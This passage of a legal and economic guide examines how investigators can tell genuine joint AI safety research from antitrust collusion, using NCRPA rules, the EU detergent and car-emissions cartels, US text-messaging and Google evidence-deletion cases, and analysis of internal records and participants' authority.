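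Most agreements about what members sell or make outside the venture also fall outside the Act. The exclusion covers any agreement "restricting, requiring, or otherwise involving" how a member markets, distributes or provides a product, with narrow exceptions for things such as licensing the venture's own inventions. Unlike the rule on exchanging information, this one has no exception for agreements that the research reasonably requires. A promise by four developers to release nothing before the spring would almost certainly fall outside the Act, however closely they connected it to their tests.

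An agreement about how members train their own models probably falls outside the Act as well. The Act excludes agreements that limit a member's other research, unless the limit is needed to prevent misuse of confidential information or the venture's results. It also excludes agreements that restrict a member's own production. A court might have to decide whether training a model is research or production, but a joint limit on training would be hard to fit within the Act either way.

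Companies that engage in an excluded activity lose the Act's protection and have to defend themselves under ordinary competition law, where a court may apply the per se rule. The exclusion does not itself make the activity illegal.

### What falling outside the notification costs

Suppose a joint programme breaks competition law and causes customers $100 million of harm. The table compares what the companies would owe if the customers sued and won.

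| What caused the harm | Test the court applies | Damages |
|---|---|---|
| Joint research within the notification | Rule of reason | $100 million plus interest |
| Joint research that the companies never notified | Rule of reason | $300 million |
| An activity the Act excludes, such as an agreement on members' launch dates | Ordinary law, possibly the per se rule | $300 million |

The companies would also pay the customers' legal costs in every case. Simple interest at an illustrative 4% for three years would narrow the gap by $12 million, so research outside the notification would cost the companies $188 million more than the same research inside it.

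A programme that expands beyond its declared scope may be only partly covered by its notification. If $60 million of the harm came from work in the original notification and $40 million from a project that the members added later and never notified, they would owe $60 million plus three times $40 million, or $180 million before interest.

The members could have avoided the extra cost by filing again. The Act lets a venture extend its protection by sending additional notifications. To keep its existing protection, the venture must send one within 90 days of a change in membership. The Justice Department's manual applies the same deadline to new activities. These later filings need only describe what has changed, so the manual tells staff to read them alongside the earlier ones. An outside investigator can read the published notices together in the same way, although their general wording will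 hide small changes.

A missing notification is a modest sign that something is wrong. A company that risks triple damages when it could have sent a short notice may have been careless, or may not have wanted to describe the new work to the government. But the omission means very little if the new work was an excluded activity, such as an agreement on launch dates, because notifying the agencies would not protect the companies. They would have no reason to do it even if they thought the agreement was lawful.

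The filing may also be hard to use in court. Under the Act, the fact that a company made a disclosure is admissible for the "sole purpose" of proving that it is entitled to the limit on damages. A plaintiff who wants to prove drift should therefore be ready to establish the declared scope from the charter and contracts too.

### Tracing how an agenda changes

Once the baseline is set, the investigator collects every agenda, set of minutes and calendar invitation, and splits them into separate items. The investigator then labels each item by subject, such as "hidden instructions" or "launch plans", and rates how close it is to the market. The first four steps of the rating scale come from the Act's definition: theory, basic technique, prototype and product. A safety programme needs a fifth step for the members' own commercial plans.

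A borderline item is close to the market if a member could use the answer to change what it sells, when it sells it or to whom, without doing any further research. Two people should classify the items separately and then compare their results. Preferably, neither should know when the companies released their products, because someone who already suspects that a meeting led to a delay will tend to find something suspicious on its agenda.

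The investigator then finds the date each new kind of item first appeared, and looks for the person who proposed it, the reason recorded at the time and any formal amendment to the scope. The log below does this for the imaginary programme on hidden instructions. The last item concerns shopping agents, AI systems that buy things online for their users.

| Month | Item | Closeness to market | Proposed by | Recorded reason | Scope amended? |
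|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Design a shared test | Basic technique | Security researcher | In the original plan | Not needed |
| May | Compare results for models on sale | Existing products | Security researcher | In the original plan | Not needed |
| July | Test unreleased models | Future products | Security researcher | One attack worked on every model tested in May | Yes |
| October | Choose a month for all members to launch shopping agents | Commercial plans | Head of product | None | No |

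The July item goes beyond the original scope, which covered only models already on sale. It also creates a new risk, because the members will learn about each other's future products. But a finding from May explains the change, a researcher proposed it, and the members amended the scope openly. The October item has no such explanation, because the members could fix the weakness in their shopping agents without launching the agents in the same month.

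Counting agenda items can mislead, since a group may spend ten minutes on five technical items and an hour on the sixth. Where the minutes or calendar entries allow it, the investigator should estimate how much time each subject took. An agenda also records only what the group planned to discuss. If a group that always circulated agendas suddenly stops, the investigator should log the date it stopped, although the cause may be innocent, such as a new secretary.

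The log should record old restrictions as well as new subjects. Satia says the restraints to worry about are those that companies could defend when a venture began but could not defend later. For example, the four developers might agree to keep an attack secret until all of them have fixed it. If they all fix it by August but still forbid their staff to discuss it the following summer, the restriction no longer serves its purpose, even though nothing new has appeared on any agenda.

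### From smaller boxes to higher prices

The European Commission's *Consumer Detergents* decision of April 13, 2011 describes a clear example of price coordination developing around a real environmental programme. The companies involved, Henkel, Procter & Gamble and Unilever, were Europe's leading makers of washing powder. They had joined an initiative through their trade association, A.I.S.E., to cut the amount of powder in each wash and the weight of the powder and its packaging.

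According to the European Commission's official summary, *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 13 kwietnia 2011 r* (2011, in Polish), the initiative did not envisage or require any talks about prices. But the industry's discussions of it led the three companies into a cartel that lasted from January 7, 2002 to March 8, 2005 and covered eight countries, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

The three companies' first agreement was close to the environmental subject. A company that moved to smaller boxes faster or more cleverly than its rivals might win customers from them, so the three agreed not to use the change to gain an advantage and to keep their market shares as they were.

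The companies also agreed not to cut prices when the boxes became smaller. Sometimes a smaller box held a more concentrated powder and did as many washes as before, so customers only missed out on a possible saving. In other cases the companies jointly reduced the number of washes in a box. If a €10 box goes from 50 washes to 45 at the same price, each wash costs about 11% more.

The companies stopped certain kinds of promotion while they introduced the new boxes, and exchanged confidential information about prices and trading terms. Finally they agreed on an open price increase for late 2004, in which the market leader in each country would raise prices first and the others would follow. Joaquín Almunia, then the EU's competition commissioner, said that after protecting their market shares and holding prices the companies "even agreed on a price increase", according to the trade magazine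 Happi.

Henkel reported the cartel in May 2008 and paid no fine. The Commission fined Procter & Gamble €211.2 million and Unilever €104 million, after reductions for cooperating with the investigation and settling. It did not accept that the environmental work explained the coordination. In its press release, which appears in Wired-Gov's *Antitrust*, it said the companies fixed prices "on their own initiative and at their own risk".

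A log of their meetings would have shown the subject moving from grams of powder to market shares and then to prices. Each company could have decided alone what to charge for the smaller boxes, with the same environmental benefit, although an agreement to shrink the boxes could easily lead rivals to discuss the price.

The environmental work continued after the fines. A.I.S.E. (2019) lists a programme from 2012 to 2014 that limited powder to 75 grams a wash, and another for liquids in 2017 and 2018. The association says its voluntary programmes halved the average dose over twenty years. It has an interest in taking the credit, but the later programmes make it unlikely that the original initiative was just an excuse to meet.

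At least in France, the same three companies were already colluding well before 2002. In December 2011 the French competition authority punished a separate detergent cartel that included them and had operated in France since 1997. Its members capped promotional discounts, for example at 15% on a 45-dose box, and checked supermarket leaflets to catch anyone who offered more, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Laundry detergents cartel* (2011). Some of the people in the environmental programme may therefore have been used to colluding before they joined it. An investigator who read only the programme's agendas could miss this and conclude that honest cooperation had slowly gone bad.

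### Joint work on cleaner exhausts

The subject changed much less in *Car Emissions*, which the Commission decided on July 8, 2021. The case concerned AdBlue, the fluid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust, but the car makers also discussed many other subjects at their technical meetings, known as "circles of five". An agenda item on AdBlue tank sizes would fit almost any description of joint work on cleaner exhausts.

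The unlawful conduct began at a meeting on June 25, 2009. The companies agreed there to use small AdBlue tanks that would last 10,000 kilometres between refills, according to the Polish edition of the European Commission's official summary, *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021). They assumed a car would use 0.8 to 1 litre of AdBlue per 1,000 kilometres, which for most manufacturers meant a tank of 8 to 10 litres.

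There were sound engineering reasons for a small tank, which weighs less, so the car burns less fuel, and leaves more room for other parts. But the companies knew that in some driving conditions their cars could remove more nitrogen oxides than the law required if they used more AdBlue. If one company had decided to use 1.5 litres per 1,000 kilometres, a 10-litre tank would have lasted only about 6,700 kilometres, so the company would have needed a larger tank or customers willing to refill more often. By settling the tank size and the distance between refills, the companies also limited how much nitrogen oxide their cars could remove.

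They signalled to each other that none of them would try to do better than the law required. They also exchanged information about tank sizes, refill distances and expected AdBlue use in their models. In 2011 they confirmed they still wanted to move to smaller tanks. The Commission treated October 1, 2014 as the end of the infringement, because at a meeting that day the companies accepted that they could not agree on a uniform tank.

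They never introduced one, and their actual tanks remained much larger than the sizes they had discussed. This did not excuse them, because a restriction by object can be unlawful even if nobody carries it out, as Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory?* explains. A failed plan by AI developers to launch together could therefore break EU law even if it never affected their release dates.

Volkswagen was fined about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by reporting the conduct in December 2015. The Commission reduced the fines by 20% because it had never before punished a cartel solely for limiting technical development. Other companies are unlikely to get the same discount now that the precedent exists.

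Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, described the car manufacturers' case as one of how "legitimate technical cooperation went wrong", in a press release reproduced in IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021). The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter from its competition department to the companies, covers the legitimate part and lists eight areas of cooperation that the department saw no reason to investigate further. The letter gives only the department's view and is not a formal decision, but it includes reasons for each area.

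Some of the permitted work was close to the finished product. The companies jointly developed a software platform that controlled the dose of AdBlue, but each set it up separately for its own cars. Their shared specifications for parts set minimum standards and left each company free to demand more. They also chose to focus their joint work on liquid systems while remaining free to develop and sell other technologies.

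Other subjects had little effect on how well a car cleaned its exhaust. A standard filler neck let drivers use any bottle or pump, and quality standards for AdBlue let its producers sell one product for every diesel car that needed it. The companies also discussed how a car should warn its driver to refill the tank, but the department doubted that the warning would influence anyone's choice of car.

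The department attached conditions to the remaining subjects. The companies could plan a network of refill points if they shared the necessary data only in anonymous and combined form. They could prepare a common position on future emissions laws, but they could not use those discussions to coordinate what they did in the market.

The investigator's log could include an extra column recording whether each item left every member free to do better than the group. The dosing software and the tanks both ended up in the car, so closeness to the market would not have separated them. Only the software left each company free to clean as thoroughly as it liked. Similarly, AI developers who agree on a minimum safety test can still compete to exceed it. But if they agree not to adopt stronger safeguards than the test requires, they have done something close to what the car makers did.

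The Commission had to narrow its case. Its formal charges in 2019 covered AdBlue systems from 2006 and filters for petrol cars. It later dropped the filters because it lacked enough evidence, and the infringement in its final decision starts with the June 2009 meeting. One dated meeting at which the companies settled something specific may be more useful to an investigator than many suspicious ones.

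### When a changed agenda is good research

Researchers may object that holding a programme to its declared scope punishes them for learning. Nobody can predict at the start everything that a year of experiments will make worth studying, and a programme that never changed its plans might not be doing serious research. AI research can move quickly from one subject to another, for instance when an evaluation reveals a flaw that only a change in training can fix. Satia says that AI collaborations "rarely stay static".

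The objection is largely right, and American law already allows for ventures to change. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* is a template for ventures whose membership, nature or objectives have changed. An investigator should expect a healthy programme to grow and treat growth alone as very weak evidence of a pretext.

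The order of events is more informative. If results prompted a change, someone should have recorded them before the new item appeared, and those results should explain why the members needed that item and not a smaller one. In the imaginary programme, an attack that worked on every model on sale is a good reason to try it on unreleased models, but not to compare those models' prices. A reason recorded only after a journalist or lawyer has asked about the new work deserves much less trust.

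A formal amendment is limited evidence in the companies' favour. It shows that the members were willing to describe the change, and perhaps that a lawyer reviewed it. But members who control a charter can amend it to include almost anything, and adding an agreement on launch dates to the list of purposes would not make that agreement lawful. A missing amendment doesn't prove much on its own either, because researchers are often bad at paperwork. A useful check is whether they also failed to amend the scope when they added harmless subjects.

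A case is difficult to judge when a real result seems to require the developers to discuss sensitive information. Suppose the four developers find an attack so serious that publishing it would put all their customers at risk. Before publishing it, they need to know that every member has fixed the problem, but the date of a fix may reveal when a new model will be released. Each member could tell an independent coordinator only whether it has finished, and the coordinator could announce when all four are ready. If they exchange full release schedules instead, the investigator should ask why the simpler method would not have worked.

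## Reading internal documents for the real purpose

Agendas and charters record what the members of a joint programme planned to do together. To learn why they wanted to do it, an investigator needs the documents each company wrote for its own use.

### How enforcers obtain the documents

Before it sues, the US Justice Department can send a company a civil investigative demand, a binding request for documents, written answers or testimony. The FTC has a similar power and can also issue subpoenas. In a criminal case, a grand jury can subpoena documents, and a judge can authorise a search.

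A company that receives a demand for documents normally negotiates with the agency over whose files to search and which search terms to use. Poorly chosen terms can miss many relevant documents. For example, if employees refer to a rival's unreleased model by a nickname, a search for its official name will not find those messages, so the investigator should ask early for a list of project code names.

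European Commission officials can inspect a company's offices without warning, copy files from its computers and phones, and seal rooms overnight. They can also read some documents that American investigators can't. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company cannot withhold its exchanges with in-house lawyers from the Commission in a competition investigation. American law generally protects such exchanges if their purpose is legal advice. If a developer's in-house lawyer wrote an email doubting that anyone would believe the safety explanation, the Commission might therefore be able to use it as evidence when American investigators could not obtain it.

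### What an AI developer's records can show

An AI developer has board papers, chat messages and meeting notes like any other company, but it also has technical records that few cartel investigators have had to read. A research roadmap sets out what a team plans to study and when. An experiment log lists each training run or test, usually with its date, settings and result. Code history records who changed the software and when. Software creates most of these logs automatically, so they are harder to rewrite afterwards than a memo.

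The table ranks the main records roughly by how much they can prove about a suspected agreement between rivals.

| Record | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Message to or from a rival | Whether the companies shared plans or sought a promise | The sender may be guessing or boasting |
| Board paper or written approval | Who decided, and which reasons they considered | Staff may have drafted it with outsiders in mind |
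| Meeting notes | What people discussed | The note-taker may leave out the important part |
| Experiment log or code history | Whether the research took place and whether anyone used it | It rarely explains why |
| Research roadmap | What the company planned before the rivals met | Research plans change often |
| Candid message between colleagues | What one employee believed | The employee may not know why the company acted |
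| Press release or statement for a lawyer | The explanation the company chose to give | The company wrote it to persuade |

Which internal documents are the best evidence depends on the question. An experiment log reveals almost nothing about whether rivals agreed on a launch date, but it may be the best evidence of whether their joint tests were real.

Transcripts of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, need particular care because they combine instructions a person typed with text the model produced in response. The instructions are good evidence of what the person wanted, but the model's text may be only a plausible guess. If an agent writes in a meeting summary that the members "agreed to align their launches", the investigator should look for a recording or question attendees, because the model may have turned a vague conversation into a firm decision.

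An explanation an employee wrote to a colleague when the company made a decision usually deserves more weight than one prepared for lawyers after a dispute began. Suppose a product manager writes in March, "We're holding the model because the evaluation team found it helps people break into bank accounts," and the company's lawyers give the same explanation in a statement in September, after a lawsuit has begun. The March message is much better evidence because the manager had no lawsuit to defend.

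Candid messages can still be wrong. People exaggerate and joke in chat, and they complain about decisions nobody has explained to them. If a researcher writes "this whole delay is just so we don't embarrass the others", an investigator learns only what the researcher suspected. The investigator can learn why the company acted from a message by someone who made the decision, such as a chief executive who writes "approved, we hold until the others are ready".

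A researcher is sometimes a better witness than an executive. The researcher who ran a joint test, for example, probably knows more about whether it really needed six months than the executive who approved the delay. The investigator should find out what each author was in a position to know and, where possible, ask them what they meant.

### Why an email about collusion did not win a trial

In a long lawsuit over the price of text messages, courts had to decide what a suspicious-looking committee and a damaging email can prove. American customers accused AT&T, Verizon, Sprint and T-Mobile of conspiring to raise the price of single messages, and also sued the carriers' trade association. The companies asked the courts to dismiss the complaint under *Twombly*.

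Judge Richard Posner, writing for a federal appeals court in Chicago in *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation* (2010), refused to dismiss customers' price-fixing complaint against four wireless carriers. The customers alleged that the carriers sold 90% of US text messaging and exchanged price information at trade association meetings. They also alleged that the carriers and two other large sellers had formed an elite "leadership council" inside the association, whose stated mission was to urge members to replace competition with "co-opetition".

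In the complaint, the customers also said that the carriers raised prices while their costs were falling steeply, which was odd because falling costs normally tempt a company to cut its price a little and win customers. The customers said the carriers had also switched all at once from varied and complicated price structures to a uniform one, then raised prices by a third at the same time.

Posner thought these allegations together made a conspiracy plausible enough to justify discovery, but he did not treat the council as proof of one. He described the exchange of prices at association meetings as "not illegal in itself", though it could make price fixing harder to detect. A complaint about an AI safety council with a similar motto would probably also need supporting allegations about how its members behaved.

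The customers then had three years of discovery. Their best find was two 2008 emails by Adrian Hurditch, a T-Mobile executive who worked on pricing but was not senior. In May he told a colleague that another increase would be "nothing more than a price gouge on consumers". In September, after Congress began asking about prices, he called T-Mobile's latest increase "colusive [sic] and opportunistic".

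The trial judge ruled for the carriers without a trial in 2014, and Posner (2015) upheld the ruling in a second *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation* opinion. The customers had treated "colusive" as a confession. Posner replied that the word has two meanings, only one of which describes something illegal.

In express collusion, companies agree on a price. In tacit collusion, each company watches the others and independently decides that a higher price will be profitable, expecting them to think the same way. Customers may pay the same amount in both cases, but section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements.

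Hurditch seems to have meant tacit collusion. In a May email, he wrote that other companies were raising prices but "that doesn't mean we have to follow". If T-Mobile had promised its rivals that it would raise prices, it would have been under heavy pressure to follow. There was also no evidence that he had ever communicated with anyone at the other carriers, and he could have learned their prices from public sources.

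The rest of the evidence was weaker than the complaint had suggested. The four carriers took ten separate steps between 2005 and late 2008 to reach 20 cents a message. T-Mobile charged 5 cents less than Sprint for most of that time. AT&T waited several months to see whether Sprint's increase would anger the public before raising its own price. Posner also doubted that the carriers would have risked prosecution to fix the price of single messages, a small and shrinking part of their business, while competing on the monthly plans that most customers were moving to.

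The association's meetings did not prove the case either. An AT&T executive had told the association's president that "we all try not to surprise each other" and that members tended to warn the group before doing something major. An investigator of an AI programme would see a message like that as valuable evidence. But companies outside the alleged conspiracy often attended the meetings, substantial time passed between the meetings and the price increases, and nobody could show what information the carriers had exchanged. Senior staff had plenty of chances to talk privately, but the customers could not show that the staff had used those chances to agree on prices.

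The customers also argued that senior managers had forced the price increases on the middle managers who normally set prices, which would make sense if only a few people at the top knew about the conspiracy. But the documents showed ordinary disagreement inside each company, and middle managers had made many of the proposals for increases. Similarly, a delay at an AI developer is easier to explain innocently if the evaluation team proposed it than if an executive ordered it just after speaking to a rival.

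Each carrier had pointed to its own study of whether a price increase would be profitable, but Posner noted that conspirators would probably write such studies too, to disguise what they were doing. AI developers that had secretly agreed to delay releases might likewise each produce a careful internal memo explaining why waiting was the right decision. Such a memo is more convincing if its reasoning depends on test results and the company would have released the model had those results been better.

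The most useful signs for an AI investigator to look for are contact and commitments between rivals. A message such as "Everyone is slow-walking their coding agents, it's basically collusion" could describe developers who are watching each other's public launches. "They confirmed they'll hold until May if we do" describes contact with a rival and a conditional promise, so it is much stronger evidence of coordination, even though it does not contain the word "collusion".

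### The dispute over evidence of intent

Judges disagree about how far to rely on documents that reveal a company's motives. The US Supreme Court supported using them in its 1918 *Chicago Board of Trade* decision, where the defendants themselves wanted the court to hear about their purpose.

In 1906 the Chicago Board of Trade, which ran the city's grain market, restricted after-hours buying of grain on its way to the city. From the end of the afternoon session, usually by two o'clock, until 9.30 the next morning, members could buy this grain only at the session's closing bid. The government called this price fixing. The board replied that it wanted to shorten working hours and end the dominance of four or five warehouse owners.

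The trial judge struck out this explanation and excluded evidence about it. The US Supreme Court held that he should have considered it, but relied on more than the board's good intentions when it upheld the rule. It found that the rule covered a small part of the grain trade for a small part of the day, had no appreciable effect on general prices and brought more of the trading into a public market. A developer that wants to rely on its safety motives should also expect to supply similar facts about its programme.

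Judge Frank Easterbrook's opinion in *A.A. Poultry Farms, Inc. v. Rose Acre Farms, Inc.* (1989) makes the best-known argument against intent evidence. Rose Acre, a highly automated egg producer, had won supermarket customers with low prices. Seven rivals accused it of selling below cost to drive them out of business, and a jury awarded them $9.3 million, which would have been tripled to $27.9 million.

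The jury had heard that Rose Acre's president told a rival, "We are going to run you out of the egg business." Its treasurer had also said that the company's costs had nothing to do with its prices. The trial judge overturned the verdict, and the appeals court agreed with him.

Easterbrook argued that a healthy competitor wants to take its rivals' customers and may be delighted when they fail, so a hostile remark can't be used to tell fair competition from an attempt to monopolise a market. He thought the treasurer's answer helped Rose Acre's case, because a seller in a competitive market has to accept the going price whatever its costs are. But a jury of non-economists could easily mistake her answer for a confession.

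Easterbrook also objected that lawyers search through huge numbers of business records for remarks that will sound bad in court, which can make a case more expensive and the verdict less accurate. He accepted that intent might occasionally help to explain unclear economic evidence, but thought those cases too rare to justify the search. His court ruled that intent could not establish liability under the Sherman Act for predatory pricing, the practice of selling cheaply to destroy rivals and charging more later. Another federal appeals court had taken the opposite view.

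His strongest argument applies only partly to joint safety work. Predatory pricing involves a company that is too hostile to its rivals, whereas the suspicion about a joint programme is that rivals have become too friendly. If a developer's head of product writes "let's bury them this spring" about another member, the remark is mildly reassuring because the two companies still seem to be competing. A message about waiting for that member is harder to explain as ordinary rivalry.

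Easterbrook's warning about misreading still applies. The customers in the text-message case named Hurditch more than 160 times in their appeal briefs, and Posner thought this wasted space they could have used for other evidence. Easterbrook also cited an earlier ruling that intent without any effect on competition can't establish a section 1 violation.

It helps to separate messages about motives from messages that record events. "I hope the others slow down too" expresses a wish that almost any company would share. "I told them our date and they told me theirs" records an exchange of competitively sensitive information. Easterbrook's objections are much stronger against the first message than the second.

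### Patterns that suggest a pretext

An internal document about a programme's purpose is more useful to investigators if they can check it against what the company did. Four patterns are worth looking for in a programme presented as safety work.

Internal documents may give a commercial reason for a decision that a developer publicly attributes to safety. Suppose four developers announce that they are delaying their new models to finish joint tests. At one of them, the board paper recommending the delay discusses only the risk of losing customers to the other three, and the tests had finished two weeks earlier. The contradiction suggests that safety was not the real reason.

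The investigator has to compare documents about the same decision. A sales team writes about revenue and a safety team about risk, so two explanations may only show that the departments have different jobs. Many companies also have several honest reasons for one decision. If the board paper gives six pages to dangerous test results and one to the commercial advantage of waiting, a press release that mentions only the danger is incomplete, but the company did not invent the danger. It is more suspicious if the people who made the decision never discussed safety.

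A safety justification may have been written after the decision it is meant to explain, so the investigator should find the earliest document that gives the safety reason and compare its date with the date of the decision. The date at the top of a document can be misleading, because a memo dated February 3 may contain a paragraph on safety that somebody added in June. Many programs save earlier drafts, which can show when the paragraph was added.

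A late explanation may be innocent, because engineers often fix an urgent problem first and write about it later. In that case, test results or messages from the time should describe the problem. An investigator who finds neither should be more sceptical.

Code history and experiment logs can show whether members acted on the programme's findings. If four companies spend a year looking for ways to make their models misbehave, at least some of them should want to fix what they find. Suppose the joint team reports 20 serious weaknesses, and after six months no member has tried to reproduce or repair any of them. Meanwhile, staff who attended the meetings have written several memos about rivals' launch plans. In that case, the members seem to have valued the meetings more than the research.

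Companies ignore a lot of good research, so the investigator needs to compare how a developer responds to joint findings with how it responds to its own. If it normally acts on half of the weaknesses its own safety team reports, ignoring 20 joint findings is strange. If it also ignores most internal findings, the joint programme may have the same problem as the rest of its safety work. A test that finds no danger may require no change, and the companies can still have learned something useful from it.

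**The budget may be too small for the stated research.** The investigator can ask a specialist what the promised work should have cost. Suppose the members announced a year of tests on eight models, which would need about five full-time researchers and $2 million of computing. If the programme had one part-time researcher and $100,000 of computing, but spent $300,000 on executive meetings, it could not have done those tests.

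A joint programme's central budget may leave out most of its resources. Each company might lend researchers and computers without charging the programme, so the investigator should check staff calendars and experiment logs before concluding that it was underfunded. A small pilot can also be sincere if the members described it as one. Underfunding is more worrying if the members knew what the research would cost, funded only a fraction of it and continued to advertise the full programme.

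These patterns are more useful together. A developer that gave the programme a tight budget may just have been stingy, but that explanation is less likely if the developer also ignored the results and privately gave a commercial reason for the meetings.

### What deleted messages can prove

An investigator may find that records of the most interesting conversations no longer exist. American companies have to preserve relevant documents once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies if a company failed to take reasonable steps to keep electronic messages and nobody can recover or replace them. If the loss harmed the other side, the court can order measures to repair the harm. The court can draw an adverse inference, which means presuming that the messages were unfavourable to the company, or let a jury do so, only if the company intended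 to deprive the other side of the evidence.

Several cases against Google tested these rules. Google's chat system deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned history on, and Google left that choice to employees even when it had a duty to preserve evidence. The US Justice Department argued that Google had failed to keep chats from May 2019 to February 2023. Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* collects court filings and rulings on these disputes. He is a longstanding critic of Google, and many of the figures come from the company's opponents. For example, an expert for Texas and other states found that at least 18,566 of the 21,269 messages in one sample (about 87%) were gone.

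Google told staff in training materials that an unrecorded chat was better than an email because the company did not keep the chat. In a 2008 memo, Kent Walker, its general counsel, asked them to think twice before writing about "hot topics". Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, admitted marking some emails as legally privileged when he only wanted to keep them confidential, according to a filing that Edelman summarises.

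In the case over Google's search monopoly, the US Justice Department asked Judge Amit Mehta to presume that chats Google had deleted were unfavourable to the company on questions including its intent. Mehta criticised "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail", as The Star's *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence* (2024) reports, but he imposed no sanction. He ruled against Google on the remaining evidence. He did not need to rule on the deletions to do so, partly because the claims did not depend on Google's intent, according to a law firm's note that Publicnow (2024) distributed.

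Judge Leonie Brinkema did much the same in the advertising technology case in April 2025. She found that Google's conduct "may well be sanctionable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says*, but saw no need for a sanction because she had already ruled for the government on the available evidence.

The deletions mattered more in a case before a jury. Epic Games, which makes the game *Fortnite*, had sued Google over its Android app store. Judge James Donato found that Google had intentionally failed to preserve evidence. According to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Amicus Brief*, which supported Epic, he allowed the jurors to infer that the missing evidence would have hurt Google. They were free to reject the inference. They found against Google in 2023, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in July 2025, according to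 JURIST's *US Ninth Circuit affirms antitrust verdict against Google as Epic Games prevails* (2025). We can't tell from the verdict how much the deleted chats influenced the jurors.

Hurditch had also asked his colleague to delete several emails, and the customers in the text-message case asked for an adverse inference. Kennelly (2014) refused in *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation*. Posner agreed that deleting emails to hide a conspiracy could have been evidence of guilt, but found it equally plausible that Hurditch had criticised his bosses and did not want them to find out. T-Mobile's rules did not require him to keep such emails, and it was odd that the "colusive" email survived if the company had been destroying evidence of a conspiracy.

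Deleted messages can help to prove that somebody wanted to hide something, and in a close case the deletion may persuade a jury. But it can't show what the messages said. It is also a poor substitute for evidence of an agreement, because even if a court presumes that one developer had a bad motive, another developer may not have promised it anything.

A lack of incriminating messages can also mislead an investigator in the company's favour. Mehta noted that the search case had none of the openly anticompetitive messages that appeared in the earlier case against Microsoft, and concluded that Google had "trained its employees, rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence". If a developer teaches its staff to keep awkward subjects out of writing, the absence of incriminating emails is weak evidence that nothing improper happened.

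AI developers have some good reasons to delete messages. For example, a chat about an attack that works on every company's model could help criminals if it leaked. The investigator should therefore find out whether the deletion rule covered all sensitive security work or only conversations with rivals, and whether anyone changed it after an inquiry began. The investigator should also ask the other members for their copies, because a company that deletes a message it sent to a competitor doesn't delete the competitor's copy.

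The European Commission can fine a company for deleting evidence, separately from any fine for joining a cartel. In June 2024 it fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million because a senior employee had deleted WhatsApp messages with a competitor during an inspection. The fine was for obstruction and did not establish that the company had joined a cartel.

Courts are starting to face similar questions about conversations with AI systems. In *United States v. Heppner*, a fraud case in February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled that legal privilege did not protect documents a defendant had created with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, even though he later gave them to his lawyers. The chatbot was not a lawyer, and he had used it on his own initiative. The same month, a federal court in Michigan protected ChatGPT material that a woman representing herself had prepared for her lawsuit,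 so the result may depend on who used the chatbot and why.

Courts have also ordered AI companies to hand over their users' conversations. In January 2026 Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to the news publishers and authors suing it over copyright.

These rulings suggest that investigators should ask for chatbot records along with email, although none of them concerned a joint safety programme. If an executive typed "rewrite this so the delay sounds like it was about safety", the request could be as revealing as a message to a colleague. If the executive asked only for a clearer draft and the chatbot added the safety explanation, investigators would need to find out whether anyone at the company had believed it.

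## Checking who takes part and what they can decide

An investigator has to find out who learned what from the joint programme, and what each of those people could change. An email that mentions a rival's launch date does little harm to competition if only a researcher who schedules safety tests reads it. But an executive who sets the company's own launch date can use the email to decide to wait for the rival or stop rushing to beat it.

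### What people at an AI developer know and can change

A participant can harm competition by revealing something useful to a rival or by acting on something a rival reveals. Those with the most to reveal often have little power to act on what they hear.

Safety researchers test models before release, so they know roughly how capable the next one is and where it fails. They can rarely change its price or launch date. But if a company lets its head of safety block a release, one who had promised a rival a delay could deliver it and present it as a safety decision.

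A post-training lead may be able to try a rival's better method within weeks of hearing about it. The initial-training lead decides how large the next model will be and what data it will learn from. Initial training can take months, so anything this person learns will reach customers more slowly. But if the initial-training leads at four companies agreed on a maximum model size, they could hold back a whole generation of models.

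Computing planners, who are easy to mistake for support staff, decide which projects get the company's chips and when. If a rival asks to postpone a joint test because its chips will be busy until June, a planner may recognise the signs of a large training run and estimate when the new model will appear. A planner can also slow their own company's next model by giving its chips to other work, without anyone announcing a delay.

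Product managers know the planned features and launch dates and can often change them. They have little to contribute to most safety tests, although they may need to help tell customers about a flaw. A chief executive may know fewer technical details but can commit the whole company. A chief executive's attendance at a yearly meeting to approve the budget is normal, but attendance at monthly technical sessions needs a better explanation.

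Job titles don't always show who has this power, because some AI developers call most of their researchers and engineers "member of technical staff". It is safer to look up who approved the last few launches and training runs, and whose objections stopped one.

### Contact between junior staff

American courts take this difference in authority into account. In *In re Baby Food Antitrust Litigation* (1999), wholesalers and supermarket chains accused Gerber, Heinz and Beech-Nut of telling each other about price increases before announcing them. Gerber had about 70% of the US market. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia refused to send the case to trial. According to the Association of Corporate Counsel, the court found that similar prices, occasional exchanges of price information between lower-level employees and exaggerated language in company documents were not enough. The Los Angeles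 Times' *Gerber Didn’t Fix Prices, Appeals Court Says* reported that executives had also been in contact about prices, but that there was too little proof of anticompetitive conduct.

If two safety researchers from rival developers gossip about a launch over lunch, the investigator needs evidence that the information reached someone who used it.

A decision-maker may also have a rival's information for innocent reasons, such as a customer passing it on. In a 2015 case about chocolate prices, the same appeals court held that possessing a competitor's information does not by itself prove joint action, according to Faegre Drinker's *Third Circuit Wraps Up Chocolate Price-Fixing Case*. The court also held that evidence of pretext alone can't get a plaintiff past summary judgment.

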